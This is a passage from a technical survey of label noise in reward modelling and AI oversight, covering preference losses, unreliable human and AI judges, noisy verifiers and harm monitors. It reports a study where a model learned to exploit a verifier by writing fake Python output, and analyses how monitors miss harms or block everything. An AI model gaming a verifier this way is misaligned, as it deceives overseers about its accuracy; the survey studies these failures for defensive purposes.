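π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) exp(r̂(x, y)/β).

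A gap of Δ therefore multiplies the odds between two responses by e^(Δ/β). Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the choices without a separate reward model, inverts the same formula and treats β ln(π/π₀) as the reward. Any compression of the gap therefore directly affects the new model's probabilities.

Suppose the original model gives three responses, with true rewards 2, 1 and 0, equally often, and β is 0.5. Training on the true rewards produces a model that gives the best response 87% of the time and has an average true reward of 1.85. With the fitted gaps of 0.34 and 0.67 from the example above, the new model gives the best response 56% of the time, and its average true reward is 1.42, still above the original model's 1. Nishimori and colleagues prove that if the fitted reward has the right order, training with a KL penalty always raises the average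 true reward, unless all responses are equally good. The size of the increase depends on the gaps.

A developer can correct a uniform compression by lowering β. If annotators halve every gap, halving β restores exactly the right model. When labels are flipped at a constant rate, no single β works. Suppose the right β is 1, and the developer rescales the rewards so that a gap of 1 has the correct effect. A gap of 5 should make the worse response 148 times less likely relative to the better one, but the rescaled rewards make it only about 9 times less likely. The model would give the worst responses too often.

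### Aiming for the order alone

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank any two responses as the true reward does, which they call order consistency. They assume that annotators are more likely to pick the better response when the reward gap is larger, and then bound how often a model that agrees with the annotators must also agree with the true order. The bound is weak because it applies only if the model disagrees with fewer than 15% of the recorded choices, which is impossible when annotators err more often than that. Even when a model disagrees with only 1% of the choices, the guarantee of correct order covers at most 60% of pairs. The sign argument above gives a stronger result when its conditions hold. If the number of choices is unlimited and annotators err less than half the time on each pair, the majority choice is right on every compared pair.

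Their experiments are more informative. They trained reward models on 40,000 simulated choices and used them to pick the best of 500 responses from each of six language models. Wrong choices became rarer as the reward gap grew, and the overall error rate ranged from 5% to 38%. When fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, Bradley–Terry models did best. At higher error rates, a simpler method that ignores the pairing did better. It uses a classifier trained to predict whether a single response will win its comparison.

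Another option is to change the loss, the penalty that training minimises. Nishimori and colleagues use symmetric losses, for which the penalties for score gaps of z and −z add up to the same constant K for every z. With a constant flip rate ε, the average loss on noisy choices is (1 − 2ε) times the average loss on clean ones, plus εK. This relation is the same for every reward model, so the best model on noisy choices is also the best on clean ones. The logistic loss, which fits the Bradley–Terry model, is not symmetric.

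In the example with A, B, M and C, a reward model trained with the sigmoid loss, which is symmetric, would rank A above B once annotators had compared the two often enough to show a reliable majority. The loss keeps falling as the gaps grow in the direction of the majority, so it is lowest when every compared pair is in the right order, but the size of a fitted gap doesn't measure the size of the true reward gap. Nishimori and colleagues note that no symmetric loss recovers the size of rewards.

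They tested the losses on 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits, where the reward was the digit itself, and measured how often the trained model scored the larger digit higher:

| Flipped choices | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic loss | 89.8% | 80.8% | 73.9% | 66.2% | 58.3% |
| Sigmoid loss | 91.2% | 88.9% | 85.6% | 80.9% | 68.8% |

Performance with the logistic loss probably declines so fast because the network memorised flipped choices during its hundred passes through the data. The sigmoid loss had a smaller advantage when the researchers trained a language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on 20,000 pairs from each of two preference datasets. On UltraFeedback, an AI judge preferred the responses of the model trained with DPO, which uses the logistic loss, to reference responses 60.3% of the time without added flips and 55.5% of the time with 40% flips. With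 the sigmoid loss, the figures were 63.3% and 60.7%. In all these experiments, every pair was equally likely to be flipped. Nishimori and colleagues expect real annotators to err more on similar responses, and leave that case to future work.

Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, find a problem with the usual losses that depends on neither the Bradley–Terry model nor noise. A neural network may be unable to give two nearly identical responses very different scores. If it can separate them by at most 0.01, ranking them wrongly raises the logistic loss by only 0.01, so a nearly minimal loss does not guarantee a correct ranking. Flipping 30% of the choices reduces this increase to 0.004. They prove that training must enforce a minimum score gap to guarantee a correct ranking, and propose a smaller minimum for responses that are closer in meaning. In their tests, models trained this way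 won 58.5% of head-to-head comparisons. But when two responses mean nearly the same thing, ranking them wrongly does little harm unless the small difference in wording matters.

### How many comparisons it takes

Im and Li analyse DPO and related methods after a limited number of training steps. For a fixed accuracy on hard-to-separate data, the number of comparisons must grow at least in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)², where ε is the flip rate, ignoring logarithmic factors. At a flip rate of 40%, that is 25 times as many comparisons as with clean choices. If the model's internal representations already separate the two kinds of example well, accuracy stays high until the flip rate is close to one half.

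Experiments on Llama-3.1-8B tested this with statements about two behaviours. The model represents statements for and against "willingness to make acausal trades" more than three times as far apart as those for and against "desire to remove safety precautions". Accuracy on the first behaviour held up under more noise, both with random flips and with choices that depended on the reward gap. Noise tolerance depends on the model as well as the data, since a smaller Llama model separated both sets of statements less well and lost accuracy at lower noise levels.

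Aouad and colleagues study how much true reward a developer can gain from M preference comparisons. They model responses as independent draws from a normal distribution and training as choosing a good one. Under this model, the gain can grow no faster than the square root of log M, however the developer uses the data. If the comparisons have Bradley–Terry randomness, the growth rate stays the same but the guaranteed gain is smaller.

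In their experiments, reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from up to 300,000 choices. For the smallest model with best-of-n sampling, the predicted curve explained 99.2% of the variation in the gain when every choice followed the scores, and 95.1% when 33.6% of the choices went against them. This is encouraging about variation in taste, but it doesn't test compression, because the random choices followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly and had no extra flips added. The fitted model therefore had the right form.

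### Graded answers and calibrated scores

Annotators can also say how much better a response is, and developers have used these grades in improvised ways. When Meta trained Llama 2, for instance, it tried requiring score gaps of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for four grades from "significantly better" to "negligibly better". In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that there is no principled way to choose these numbers. Their model instead learns thresholds along with the rewards, and a stronger grade becomes more likely when the reward gap passes a higher threshold. On new pairs, the predicted grade was within one level of the annotator's about 85% of the time.

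Grades give more information about relative size than bare choices do, but they don't determine the unit of reward, because doubling the rewards, the thresholds and the spread of annotators' errors leaves the probability of each grade unchanged. Afsharrad and colleagues encounter a related problem in training. If the model can put every training pair in its correct interval, the solution has no finite scale unless they add a penalty on large values.

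If the unit of reward is wrong, probabilities computed from the scores are miscalibrated. Suppose one response is 2 better than each of three equally good rivals. The natural extension of the Bradley–Terry model to four responses gives it a 71% chance of being an annotator's favourite. If 30% of the preference labels are flipped, the gap appears to be only 0.63, and the estimated chance falls to 38%.

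Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, measured calibration on RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which one of four responses is correct. They converted each reward model's scores into four probabilities, grouped similar probabilities, and compared each group's average probability with the share of its responses that were correct. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, though not always. This relationship was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic responses, and weakest for mathematics and exact instructions, where a small slip can make a response entirely wrong.

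A model can be perfectly calibrated on this measure even if its scores don't distinguish correct responses from incorrect ones. For example, a model that gives every response a 25% chance is perfectly calibrated, because one response in four is correct. The benchmark tests whether scores predict correctness, while the Bradley–Terry model predicts which responses people will choose. If people are often confident and wrong, a reward model could match their choices perfectly and still be overconfident about correctness.

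### Do errors really fall as the gap grows?

Much of this work assumes that annotators find large reward gaps easier to judge. Sun and colleagues cite psychological research for this assumption but do not test it. Their annotators, like those of Aouad and colleagues, are reward models with simulated errors. The evidence from people is indirect because it involves experts' ratings and AI judges' confidence, which are not the same as reward gaps. Du and Cai's crowd workers erred most on headlines that experts rated near neutral, and the AI judges in the SCOPE experiments agreed with people more often when the judges were confident.

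The overall rate of disagreement doesn't help much either in telling recording mistakes from differences in taste. Im and Li cite estimates that more than 25% of the choices in HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset, are noisy. In simulations by Aouad and colleagues, choices went against the true reward even more often, although none were recorded incorrectly. A rate of this size could therefore come entirely from differences in taste over close pairs.

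A more serious objection is that flips may depend on features such as length or persuasiveness instead of the gap. In Sun and colleagues' account of the Bradley–Terry model, annotators' biases have the same distribution for every response. Suppose instead that annotators add an average bonus b(A) to response A because it is long or confidently written. The probability of choosing A is then σ(Δ + b(A) − b(B)), and a reward model learns r + b instead of r. If the better response's reward is higher by 1 but the other response has a bonus of 1.5, annotators choose the better response only 38% of the time. Equal flip rates would have to be 76% to produce that figure.

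None of the checks described so far would reveal the bonus. The Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly, the gaps are additive, and the choices pass the test for a single scale, because r + b is such a scale. An annotator who consistently likes long answers would also make the same choice when asked twice.

Evidence that errors fall as the gap grows would not rule out such a bonus either. Suppose true rewards and bonuses are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. The majority of annotators then choose the worse response in 24% of pairs with a true gap of 0.5, in 8% of pairs with a gap of 1, and in 0.2% of pairs with a gap of 2. Averaged over pairs, this looks like gap-dependent noise with a flip rate below one half. But when the bonuses favor the worse response by more than the true gap, the flip rate for that pair is above one half, and the reward model learns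 the wrong order. This happens in about 15% of response pairs drawn at random.

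## Do real labellers err less than half the time on every input?

Labellers usually err less than half the time on average, but several studies have found groups of inputs on which they are usually wrong. The assumption that the flip rate is below one half on every input is easier to refute than to confirm. When the true answers are certain, an average error rate above one half in a group proves that the flip rate exceeds one half on at least some of its inputs, but an average below one half does not prove that the flip rate is below one half on any particular input.

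### Crowd workers and small photographs

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) hired crowd workers to label the images in CIFAR-10N for *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*. A single worker was wrong about 18% of the time. The worst set has a higher error rate, 40.21%, because it uses a wrong label whenever any of an image's three workers gave one. If each worker independently has a 21% chance of mislabelling an image, the worst set will probably have a wrong label for it.

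The errors tended to fall on the same images. A majority vote of three workers was wrong on 9.03% of images, but it would have been wrong on at most 8.3% if workers erred independently and had the same chance of error on every image.

Zhu and colleagues estimated how often the noise in the worst set changes the most likely label. They trained one linear classifier on the clean labels and another on the worst set, both with DINOv2 features, and treated their outputs as the clean and noisy posteriors. They then computed relative signal strength for each test image, which is zero where the two classifiers prefer different labels. They conjecture that this happens on at most 4% of inputs. On the other inputs, the wrong labels don't change which label is most likely.

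The estimate can miss images that most workers mislabel. The worst set has only one label per image, which is too few to estimate that image's noisy posterior, so the linear classifier pools images with similar features. Suppose workers nearly always mistake one odd-looking cat for a dog but label similar cats correctly. Both classifiers will call it a cat, so the estimate will not count the reversal. The 4% therefore describes what a learner with very good features would lose, which may be much less than the share of images that most workers get wrong.

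CIFAR-100N, with 100 classes, has clearer failures. For pine trees, shrews and streetcars, the workers' most common label was wrong. They used the label "streetcar" only about 200 times, though the dataset has 500 streetcars, so they mislabelled at least 60% of them. Some apparent errors are debatable, though. When a photograph shows a man holding a flatfish, the official label is "flatfish", but workers often chose "man".

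### Errors that depend on the input

Wei and colleagues also tested whether the workers' errors depend on anything besides the true class. They grouped the images of each class into five clusters by similarity and compared the error patterns across clusters with those of simulated noise that depends only on the class. The two differed by far more than chance would explain (p = 1.8 × 10⁻³⁶).

Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption*, ran a different test on Clothing1M, a million noisily labelled clothing photographs in 14 classes. If the noise were class-conditional, meaning that errors depended only on the true class, even a perfect classifier could do no better than predict the most common noisy label for each true class. It would disagree with at least 38.2% of the noisy labels. A network trained on half of the photographs disagreed with only 16.1% of the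 labels in the other half. The chance of such a result under class-conditional noise is below 10⁻²¹²⁵⁰. This bound doesn't account for error in the estimated noise rates, but the gap between 16.1% and 38.2% is wide.

The network did so well because it had learned the mistakes in the labels. Wei and colleagues cite an estimate that 38% of the labels in Clothing1M are wrong. The network disagrees with only 16% of the labels, so it must repeat the wrong label on at least 22% of the photographs. This suggests that the noise changes the most likely label far more often in Clothing1M than in CIFAR-10N, even though the share of wrong labels is about the same as in CIFAR-10N's worst set.

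In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) present a newer benchmark in which the cause of the errors is explicit. They blurred, fogged or otherwise degraded the inputs of three datasets and had four or five models label the results. This gave 90 sets of labels with error rates from 5.9% to 75%. In every set, the error pattern varied between inputs of the same class. That is almost guaranteed when models supply the labels, because their outputs differ from one input to the next.

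The models' choice of wrong label is more informative. Under severe pixel noise, they labelled many kinds of image "frog", and under blur they favoured "cat". Errors concentrated on one wrong label can make it more common than the true label at a much lower error rate than errors spread over all the classes. Mild fog, frost and changes in brightness produced label distributions closest to those of human annotators, so the most extreme settings may be weak evidence about people.

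### People judging answers they cannot check

Overseeing a capable AI model is harder than naming an animal. In the first experiment of *Confirmation bias*, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban, and could consult GPT-3.5. The researchers chose the questions so that GPT-3.5 alone got three right and one wrong. Participants got 71% right overall, slightly less than the model's 75%. On the questions the model got wrong, they gave only 72 right answers out of 192 (37.5%). In 20 of those 72 cases, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation, so the participants' judgment contributed little.

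In the second experiment, 106 freelancers spent about 20 minutes per question checking GPT-4's answers online. This made them more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones.

Those models are old, but later experiments also find that people's accuracy can be close to or below one half. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked high school graduates to judge a reasoning model's answers to very hard science and mathematics exam problems. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each correct judgment. They accepted 54% of the wrong answers when they saw only the answer, 58% when they also saw an explanation in its favour, and 47% when they saw arguments on both sides. With 25 people in each condition and four wrong answers per person, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so none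 of these rates is clearly above or below one half.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, studied 507 people judging claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. Before any help, 41.3% of the judges in the main debate experiment chose the true claim. After reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, 57.6% did. A single AI adviser, assigned to argue for either the true or the false claim, made no significant difference (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The starting figures partly reflect the design, which ensured that about half of the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. A common misconception can therefore push accuracy below one half, but the figures do not measure how often this happens in practice.

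Breaking a hard task into easier judgments may help, but *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that in hard-to-supervise research, some of those judgments will probably remain so difficult that experts disagree about them.

### AI judges and weak supervisors

The accuracy of AI judges can fall much further below one half on some kinds of input. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 language models judged AI-written feedback on 366 faulty student programs. Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would still be right 91% of the time overall.

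In Im's study of customer-service agents, the main AI judge passed 39.9% of the episodes that people had failed, but it passed at least 10 of the 11 policy violations mentioned earlier. A judge with a 50% error rate on such violations would do that less than 1% of the time. The judge may have missed some failures because it read shortened transcripts, and 57 of the 120 labelled episodes exceeded its length limit.

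Very small models can be wrong about half the time on an entire benchmark. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested AI judges on LLMBar, a set of 419 adversarial pairs of responses. Qwen3-1.7B, the weakest judge, chose the better response 46.3% of the time (95% interval 41.6% to 51.1%). The largest model in the same family reached 67.8%, and the best judge, GLM-5.1, reached 90.0%. Better judges therefore reduce the problem, but they could still be wrong at least half the time on some inputs if their errors are concentrated there.

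### What repeated labelling can fix

Suppose a labeller errs 40% of the time on every question. Its errors are random, and a majority vote over independent answers removes them. Now suppose the labeller errs 20% of the time on half of the questions and 60% on the other half. The average is the same, but more votes no longer help:

| Votes per question | Majority wrong, 40% errors on every question | Majority wrong, 20% on half and 60% on half |
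|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 5 | 32% | 37% |
| 25 | 15% | 42% |
| 101 | 2% | 49% |

In the second case, the votes settle on the right answer to half of the questions and the wrong answer to the other half. The accuracy of a very large vote is therefore the share of questions on which the labeller errs less than half the time, as the assumption requires.

Yang and colleagues sampled Qwen3-1.7B's verdict once, three times and five times per pair, and accuracy was 46.3%, 47.5% and 48.2%. Errors on repeated votes had a correlation of at least 0.94 for the Qwen3 models, so five votes carried little more information than one. Qwen3-1.7B was almost always right on some pairs and almost always wrong on others, so the assumption that a labeller errs less than half the time fails on roughly half of the pairs. If a judge with 90% accuracy repeated its errors as consistently, the assumption would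 fail on about 10% of pairs.

Using different judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Jain and colleagues' majority vote of 14 models caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. When they instead rejected any feedback that at least four models rejected, they caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. Yang and colleagues found that mixed panels did worse than they would if the judges' errors were independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a comparison of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues, in which larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

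Some of this correlation arises because certain inputs are hard for every judge. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, looked for contradictions in which an AI judge prefers summary A to B, B to C, and C to A. When four AI judges compared summaries for coherence, at most 4.1% of triples were contradictory on average, but a third to a half of the documents had at least one contradiction. For one judge, 30% of the triples for a single document were contradictory. On three of four quality criteria, the judges' scores also tended to be least reliable on the same documents. Counting contradictions misses consistent errors, however, because a judge that always prefers the same wrong answer never contradicts itself.

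People may share fewer mistakes than AI models do. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, weighting human judges' votes by their confidence raised accuracy from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, while panels of AI judges showed no significant gain. Discussion can also spread errors. When a panel consisted of copies of the same AI model, a lone judge with the right answer switched to the others' answer more often than a lone judge with the wrong one.

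### Missed flaws and false alarms

Under instance-only noise, a judge would reject sound work as often as it accepts equally hard flawed work. The evidence points the other way:

| Judge and task | Flawed work accepted | Sound work rejected |
|---|---|---|
| People judging exam answers alone (Palod and colleagues) | 54.2% | 39.6% |
| People who also saw an explanation in favour | 58.0% | 26.0% |
| People who saw arguments on both sides | 46.9% | 32.3% |
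| AI judge of customer-service episodes (Im) | 39.9% | 1.8% |
| Most AI judges of programming feedback (Jain and colleagues) | over 75% | under 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same feedback | 46.5% | 16.2% |

The explanation supporting the answer made people more willing to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. This widened the gap between how often they accepted wrong answers and how often they rejected right ones.

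The true gap may be even wider, because some apparent false alarms point to real errors. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) reviewed 25 cases in which an AI judge had flagged an answer that the reference labels treated as sound. In 22 cases the judge had found a different, real error, and in none was the flag clearly a false alarm. But missed flaws are not always more common than false alarms. Im's stronger judge made mostly false alarms once it had the policy document.

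Even when both error rates are below one half, a difference between them can make the less likely answer the most common label if the likelier answer's lead is too small to offset it. If the main judge in Im's study had two error rates that stayed the same across all kinds of episode, "pass" would be its most common verdict on any kind that succeeds more than 17% of the time.

### How many trusted labels a test takes

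Noisy labels alone cannot show whether labellers err less than half the time on every input, because a labeller who is usually wrong can produce the same data as one who is usually right. Even testing whether flip rates differ between classes requires outside information. The test in *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2021) requires the user to supply an anchor point, an input whose true class probabilities are known, and assumes that the noise depends only on the input's true class.

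A sample of trusted labels can test the average flip rate in a chosen group. Suppose the true rate is 40%. To have an 80% chance of showing that it is below 50%, with at most a 5% chance of wrongly clearing a group whose rate is 50%, an overseer needs about

n = [(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(0.4 × 0.6)) / (0.5 − 0.4)]² ≈ 153

trusted labels, by the normal approximation. The labeller would then make about 61 errors, compared with about 77 at a rate of 50%. The number depends heavily on how close the rate is to one half:

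| True flip rate | Trusted labels needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 15 |
| 30% | 37 |
| 40% | 153 |
| 45% | 617 |

The overseer has to test flawed and sound work separately, because a low error rate on one can hide a high error rate on the other. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses human labels to estimate an AI judge's accuracy separately on correct and incorrect responses. If only 7.5% of the work is flawed, as in Jain and colleagues' data, finding 153 flawed items takes about 2,040 randomly chosen ones. With 20 groups to test, keeping the chance of wrongly clearing any of them below 5% raises the requirement from 153 to about 330 labels per group.

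The groups must also be defined by things the overseer can see in advance, such as the topic or the length of an answer. In *Confirmation bias*, the revealing group was the questions that the AI gets wrong, but an overseer can identify those only after learning the right answers.

Passing the test is weak evidence about individual inputs. If the average flip rate is 40%, the rate could be one half or more on up to 80% of the group, twice the average. A much lower average gives a useful limit. If a labeller makes no errors on 300 randomly chosen cases, we can be 95% confident that the average is below 1%, and therefore that the flip rate reaches one half on fewer than 2% of inputs.

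All this assumes the trusted labels are right. As in conformal calibration, independent random errors in these labels only make the test harder to pass, while mistakes the experts share with the labeller make the group look safer than it is.

Testing a sample of inputs cannot establish that the flip rate is below half on every input. To check the flip rate on a particular input, the overseer needs to know the true answer, and an overseer who knows it doesn't need the labeller's answer.

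## Which oversight decisions need more than the most likely answer?

Suppose labellers err less than half the time on every input, and equally often whichever label is true. A model trained on enough of their labels then gives the most likely answer for every input. Whether that is enough depends on what the overseer has to decide.

| Decision | What the overseer needs to know |
|---|---|
| Accept or reject when both mistakes cost the same | The most likely answer |
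| Grade other systems on questions with a certain answer | The most likely answer |
| Inspect the k cases most likely to be faulty | The order of the probabilities |
| Accept or reject when one mistake costs more | Whether the probability exceeds a cutoff other than 1/2 |
| Decide alone or ask a person | Whether the probability lies between two cutoffs |
| Combine several warnings or estimate total harm | The probabilities themselves |

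Grading a system by how often it agrees with the most likely answer requires that answer to be certain, because otherwise some disagreements add more error than others. Suppose system A disagrees with the most likely answer on 10% of inputs, where that answer is only 55% likely, and system B disagrees with it on 5% of inputs, where it is certain. B agrees more often, but its disagreements add 5 percentage points of error, while A's add only 1.

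### Training against a noisy verifier

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model writes several answers to a question, a verifier gives each one a reward of 1 or 0, and the training algorithm makes answers with above-average rewards more likely. The verifier may be a set of software tests, a program that checks the final answer against a key, or another language model.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what happens when the verifier makes random errors. If it rejects a share FN of correct answers and accepts a share FP of wrong ones, a correct answer earns 1 − FN on average and a wrong one earns FP. The difference is

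J = 1 − FN − FP.

In the simplest version of the mathematical model, the share p of wrong answers falls at a rate proportional to J p²(1 − p)²/σ(p), where σ(p) is the standard deviation of the rewards. So p falls towards zero if J is positive and the language model sometimes answers correctly, but rises towards one if J is negative. In experiments with a small model writing Python code, accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

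This condition is weaker than the one that preserves a classifier's best decision, because this kind of training compares answers with one another, while a classifier compares each noisy posterior with 1/2. The EduPanel experts' flip rates of 56% and 10% could lead a classifier to approve everything, but J is 0.34, so correct outputs would still receive more reward on average than faulty ones.

If correct and wrong answers are mislabeled at the same rate ε, J is 1 − 2ε, and the noise multiplies the margin by the same factor. Rad and colleagues estimate that training takes about twice as many steps when J is 0.5 as when J is 1. Their formulas imply a longer delay near the end. With a perfect verifier, reducing the share of wrong answers to 0.1% takes about 3.2 times as many total steps as reducing it to 1%. If the verifier rejects some correct answers, it takes 10 times as many.

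*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors. In one, Qwen2.5-7B's score on a mathematics benchmark rose from 4.8% to 72.0% with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, and to 75.9% with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, which J does not predict. The kind of error also matters at a fixed J. In the coding experiments of Rad and colleagues, accuracy was 20.8% without noise. At J = 0.3, it was 16.0% when the verifier mostly erred by rejecting correct code and 14.6% when it mostly erred by accepting wrong code. The formula suggests this is because accepting many wrong answers when most answers are wrong makes the rewards more variable, and a larger σ(p) slows learning.

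Noise also changes the final result if developers penalise departures from the original model, as when they train language models on preferences. The average reward gap between correct and wrong answers is J instead of 1, so training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(J/β) instead of e^(1/β). If the original model is right 10% of the time and β is 0.25, training with a perfect verifier raises its accuracy to 86%, but training with J = 0.5 raises it to only 45%.

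### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

The result for J assumes that all wrong answers to a question have the same chance of passing. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when these chances differ. They trained models on decimal sums with a verifier that accepted every correct answer and any answer containing a chosen word. Gupta and Joshi report that in one of these experiments, the model reached 85.6% accuracy with a correct verifier. When the word was "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When the word was "python", it ended at 0.6% because the model had learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented output.

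The verifier's initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. The model could collapse even when very few of its early answers contained the word. In ordinary classification, errors on 1% of inputs can change the best decision on at most 1% of inputs. In reinforcement learning, training changes which answers the model writes, so a rare error can become common.

A flip rate below one half on every possible answer would prevent this, because every correct answer would then earn more than 1/2 on average and every wrong answer would earn less. But the flip rate was 100% for wrong answers containing "python".

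Wrong answer keys cause a milder version of the problem. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) found correct answers in training data that earlier work had described as entirely wrong. After they removed these, models trained on the remaining wrong answers did 8–10% worse on mathematics benchmarks than models trained on clean data. A wrong key rewards the same mistake every time, so more attempts at the question do not average out the error.

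A verifier can also measure the wrong thing. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a small model rewarded only for using the right format learned to use it 97% of the time, but its accuracy rose only a third as much as with exact grading.

### When one mistake costs more than the other

Ranking cases by their chance of a fault is enough to choose which ones to inspect when the number of inspections is fixed. Deciding how many to inspect requires more than the ranking, because another inspection is worthwhile only if the chance of a fault times the harm of missing it outweighs the effort of inspecting.

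Costs enter directly when a monitor has to release or block each output of an AI system. Suppose releasing a harmful output costs 20 times as much as blocking a harmless one. If h is the probability that an output is harmful, releasing it has an expected cost of 20h and blocking it has an expected cost of 1 − h. The monitor should therefore block when

20h > 1 − h, or h > 1/21 ≈ 4.8%.

Suppose the monitor has learned the noisy posterior exactly and treats it as h, the true probability that an output is harmful. If reviewers flip 10% of all labels at random, the noisy posterior is 0.1 + 0.8h. If they miss half of the harmful outputs and raise no false alarms, it is 0.5h.

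| True chance of harm | Cheaper action | Estimate with 10% random flips | Monitor's action | Estimate when reviewers miss half | Monitor's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Release | 10.0% | Block | 0% | Release |
| 2% | Release | 11.6% | Block | 1% | Release |
| 8% | Block | 16.4% | Block | 4% | Release |
| 12% | Block | 19.6% | Block | 6% | Block |

With random flips, the estimate never falls below 10%, so the monitor blocks everything. This errs on the side of caution, because equal flip rates below one half can only make small risks look larger. When reviewers miss half of the harm, the monitor releases every output with a risk of up to 9.5%. The correct cutoffs on the noisy posterior would be 13.8% with random flips and 2.4% with missed harms, but finding them requires knowing the flip rates.

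Blocking 1,000 harmless outputs is as bad as releasing 50 harmful ones, so too much caution can also be a serious mistake. But an overseer will notice a monitor that blocks everything and will struggle to notice missed harms. Among 1,000 outputs with an 8% risk, 80 are harmful and the reviewers find 40, exactly as many as the monitor predicted. Many real judges do worse than these reviewers, including most of the AI judges of programming feedback.

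Raising an overly cautious cutoff to get some outputs released can also be dangerous if the flip rate varies. Suppose reviewers flip 30% of labels on a hard topic and 2% on an easy one. A harmless output on the hard topic has a noisy posterior of 30%, while an output with an 8% risk on the easy topic has a noisy posterior of 9.7%. Any cutoff high enough to release the harmless output also releases the risky one.

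### Capping one kind of error

When costs are hard to state, an overseer can instead limit the share of harmful outputs that the monitor misses, then minimise the share of harmless outputs that it blocks. Statisticians call this Neyman–Pearson classification. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* tests it on simulated data. In one simulation, 10% of the examples recorded in each class really belonged to the other, and the target was to misclassify at most 5% of a protected class. With 5,000 examples recorded in each class, the results were:

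| Method | Protected class misclassified | Other class misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the noise | 0.6% | 62.2% |
| Earlier correction, given the true mislabelled shares | 3.8% | 32.6% |
| The paper's method, which estimates the noise | 5.0% | 27.9% |

Ignoring the noise was so cautious because it counts some correct releases as misses. If the protected class is harmful outputs, one tenth of the outputs recorded as harmful are actually harmless, and releasing any of them counts as a missed harm. Releasing 38% of harmless outputs therefore adds 3.8 percentage points to the apparent miss rate, which is most of the 5% allowance.

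The paper's method can estimate the noise because it assumes that the noise is class-conditional and that the logarithm of the ratio between the class distributions is a linear function of chosen features. When the simulated data violated the second assumption, the method misclassified up to about 6% of the protected class. With more than two classes, ignoring the noise is not always the cautious choice. In a three-class simulation with about 7% of labels wrong, a method that ignored the noise misclassified 16% of a class whose limit was 12%.

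A cap on missed harms is also less affected when reviewers miss half of the harmful outputs. If reviewers miss harms at random and raise no false alarms, the outputs they record as harmful are a representative sample of all harmful outputs. A monitor that catches 95% of the recorded harms therefore catches 95% of all harms, even though its estimated probabilities of harm are half the true ones. But if reviewers miss the subtle cases, the sample contains mostly blatant ones, and the monitor may catch far fewer than 95% of all harms.

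### When to ask a person

An overseer can also leave some decisions to a person. Suppose a wrong decision costs 1 and asking costs c, and the person is always right. Deciding alone has an expected cost equal to the chance that the most likely answer is wrong, which is 1 − max(η, 1 − η). Asking is therefore at least as cheap when

max(η, 1 − η) ≤ 1 − c.

Under Chow's 1970 rule, if asking is a fifth as bad as making a mistake, the system should decide alone only when it is more than 80% sure. If asking is at least half as bad as a mistake, the system should never ask, because with two classes the most likely answer is wrong at most half the time.

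Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020) point out in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* that the rule does not require the exact probability. With two classes, it is enough to train one classifier to find where η exceeds c and another to find where it exceeds 1 − c, and to refer an input to a person when η lies between the cutoffs. But label noise moves both cutoffs. With c = 0.2 and a flip rate of 10% everywhere, a noisy posterior of 0.8 corresponds to a clean one of 0.875, so the system refers cases with 80% to 87.5% certainty that it could have decided alone. If the flip rate is at least c on every input, the system refers every case. Conformal methods similarly withhold too many answers when their calibration labels are noisy.

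*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) treats Chow's rule as the special case in which the second decision-maker makes no mistakes. If the second decision-maker is a person who errs with probability e(x), asking them reduces the expected loss only when the system's chance of error exceeds c + e(x), where c is the penalty for asking. The overseer therefore has to know where people do better than the system, as well as where the system is unsure.

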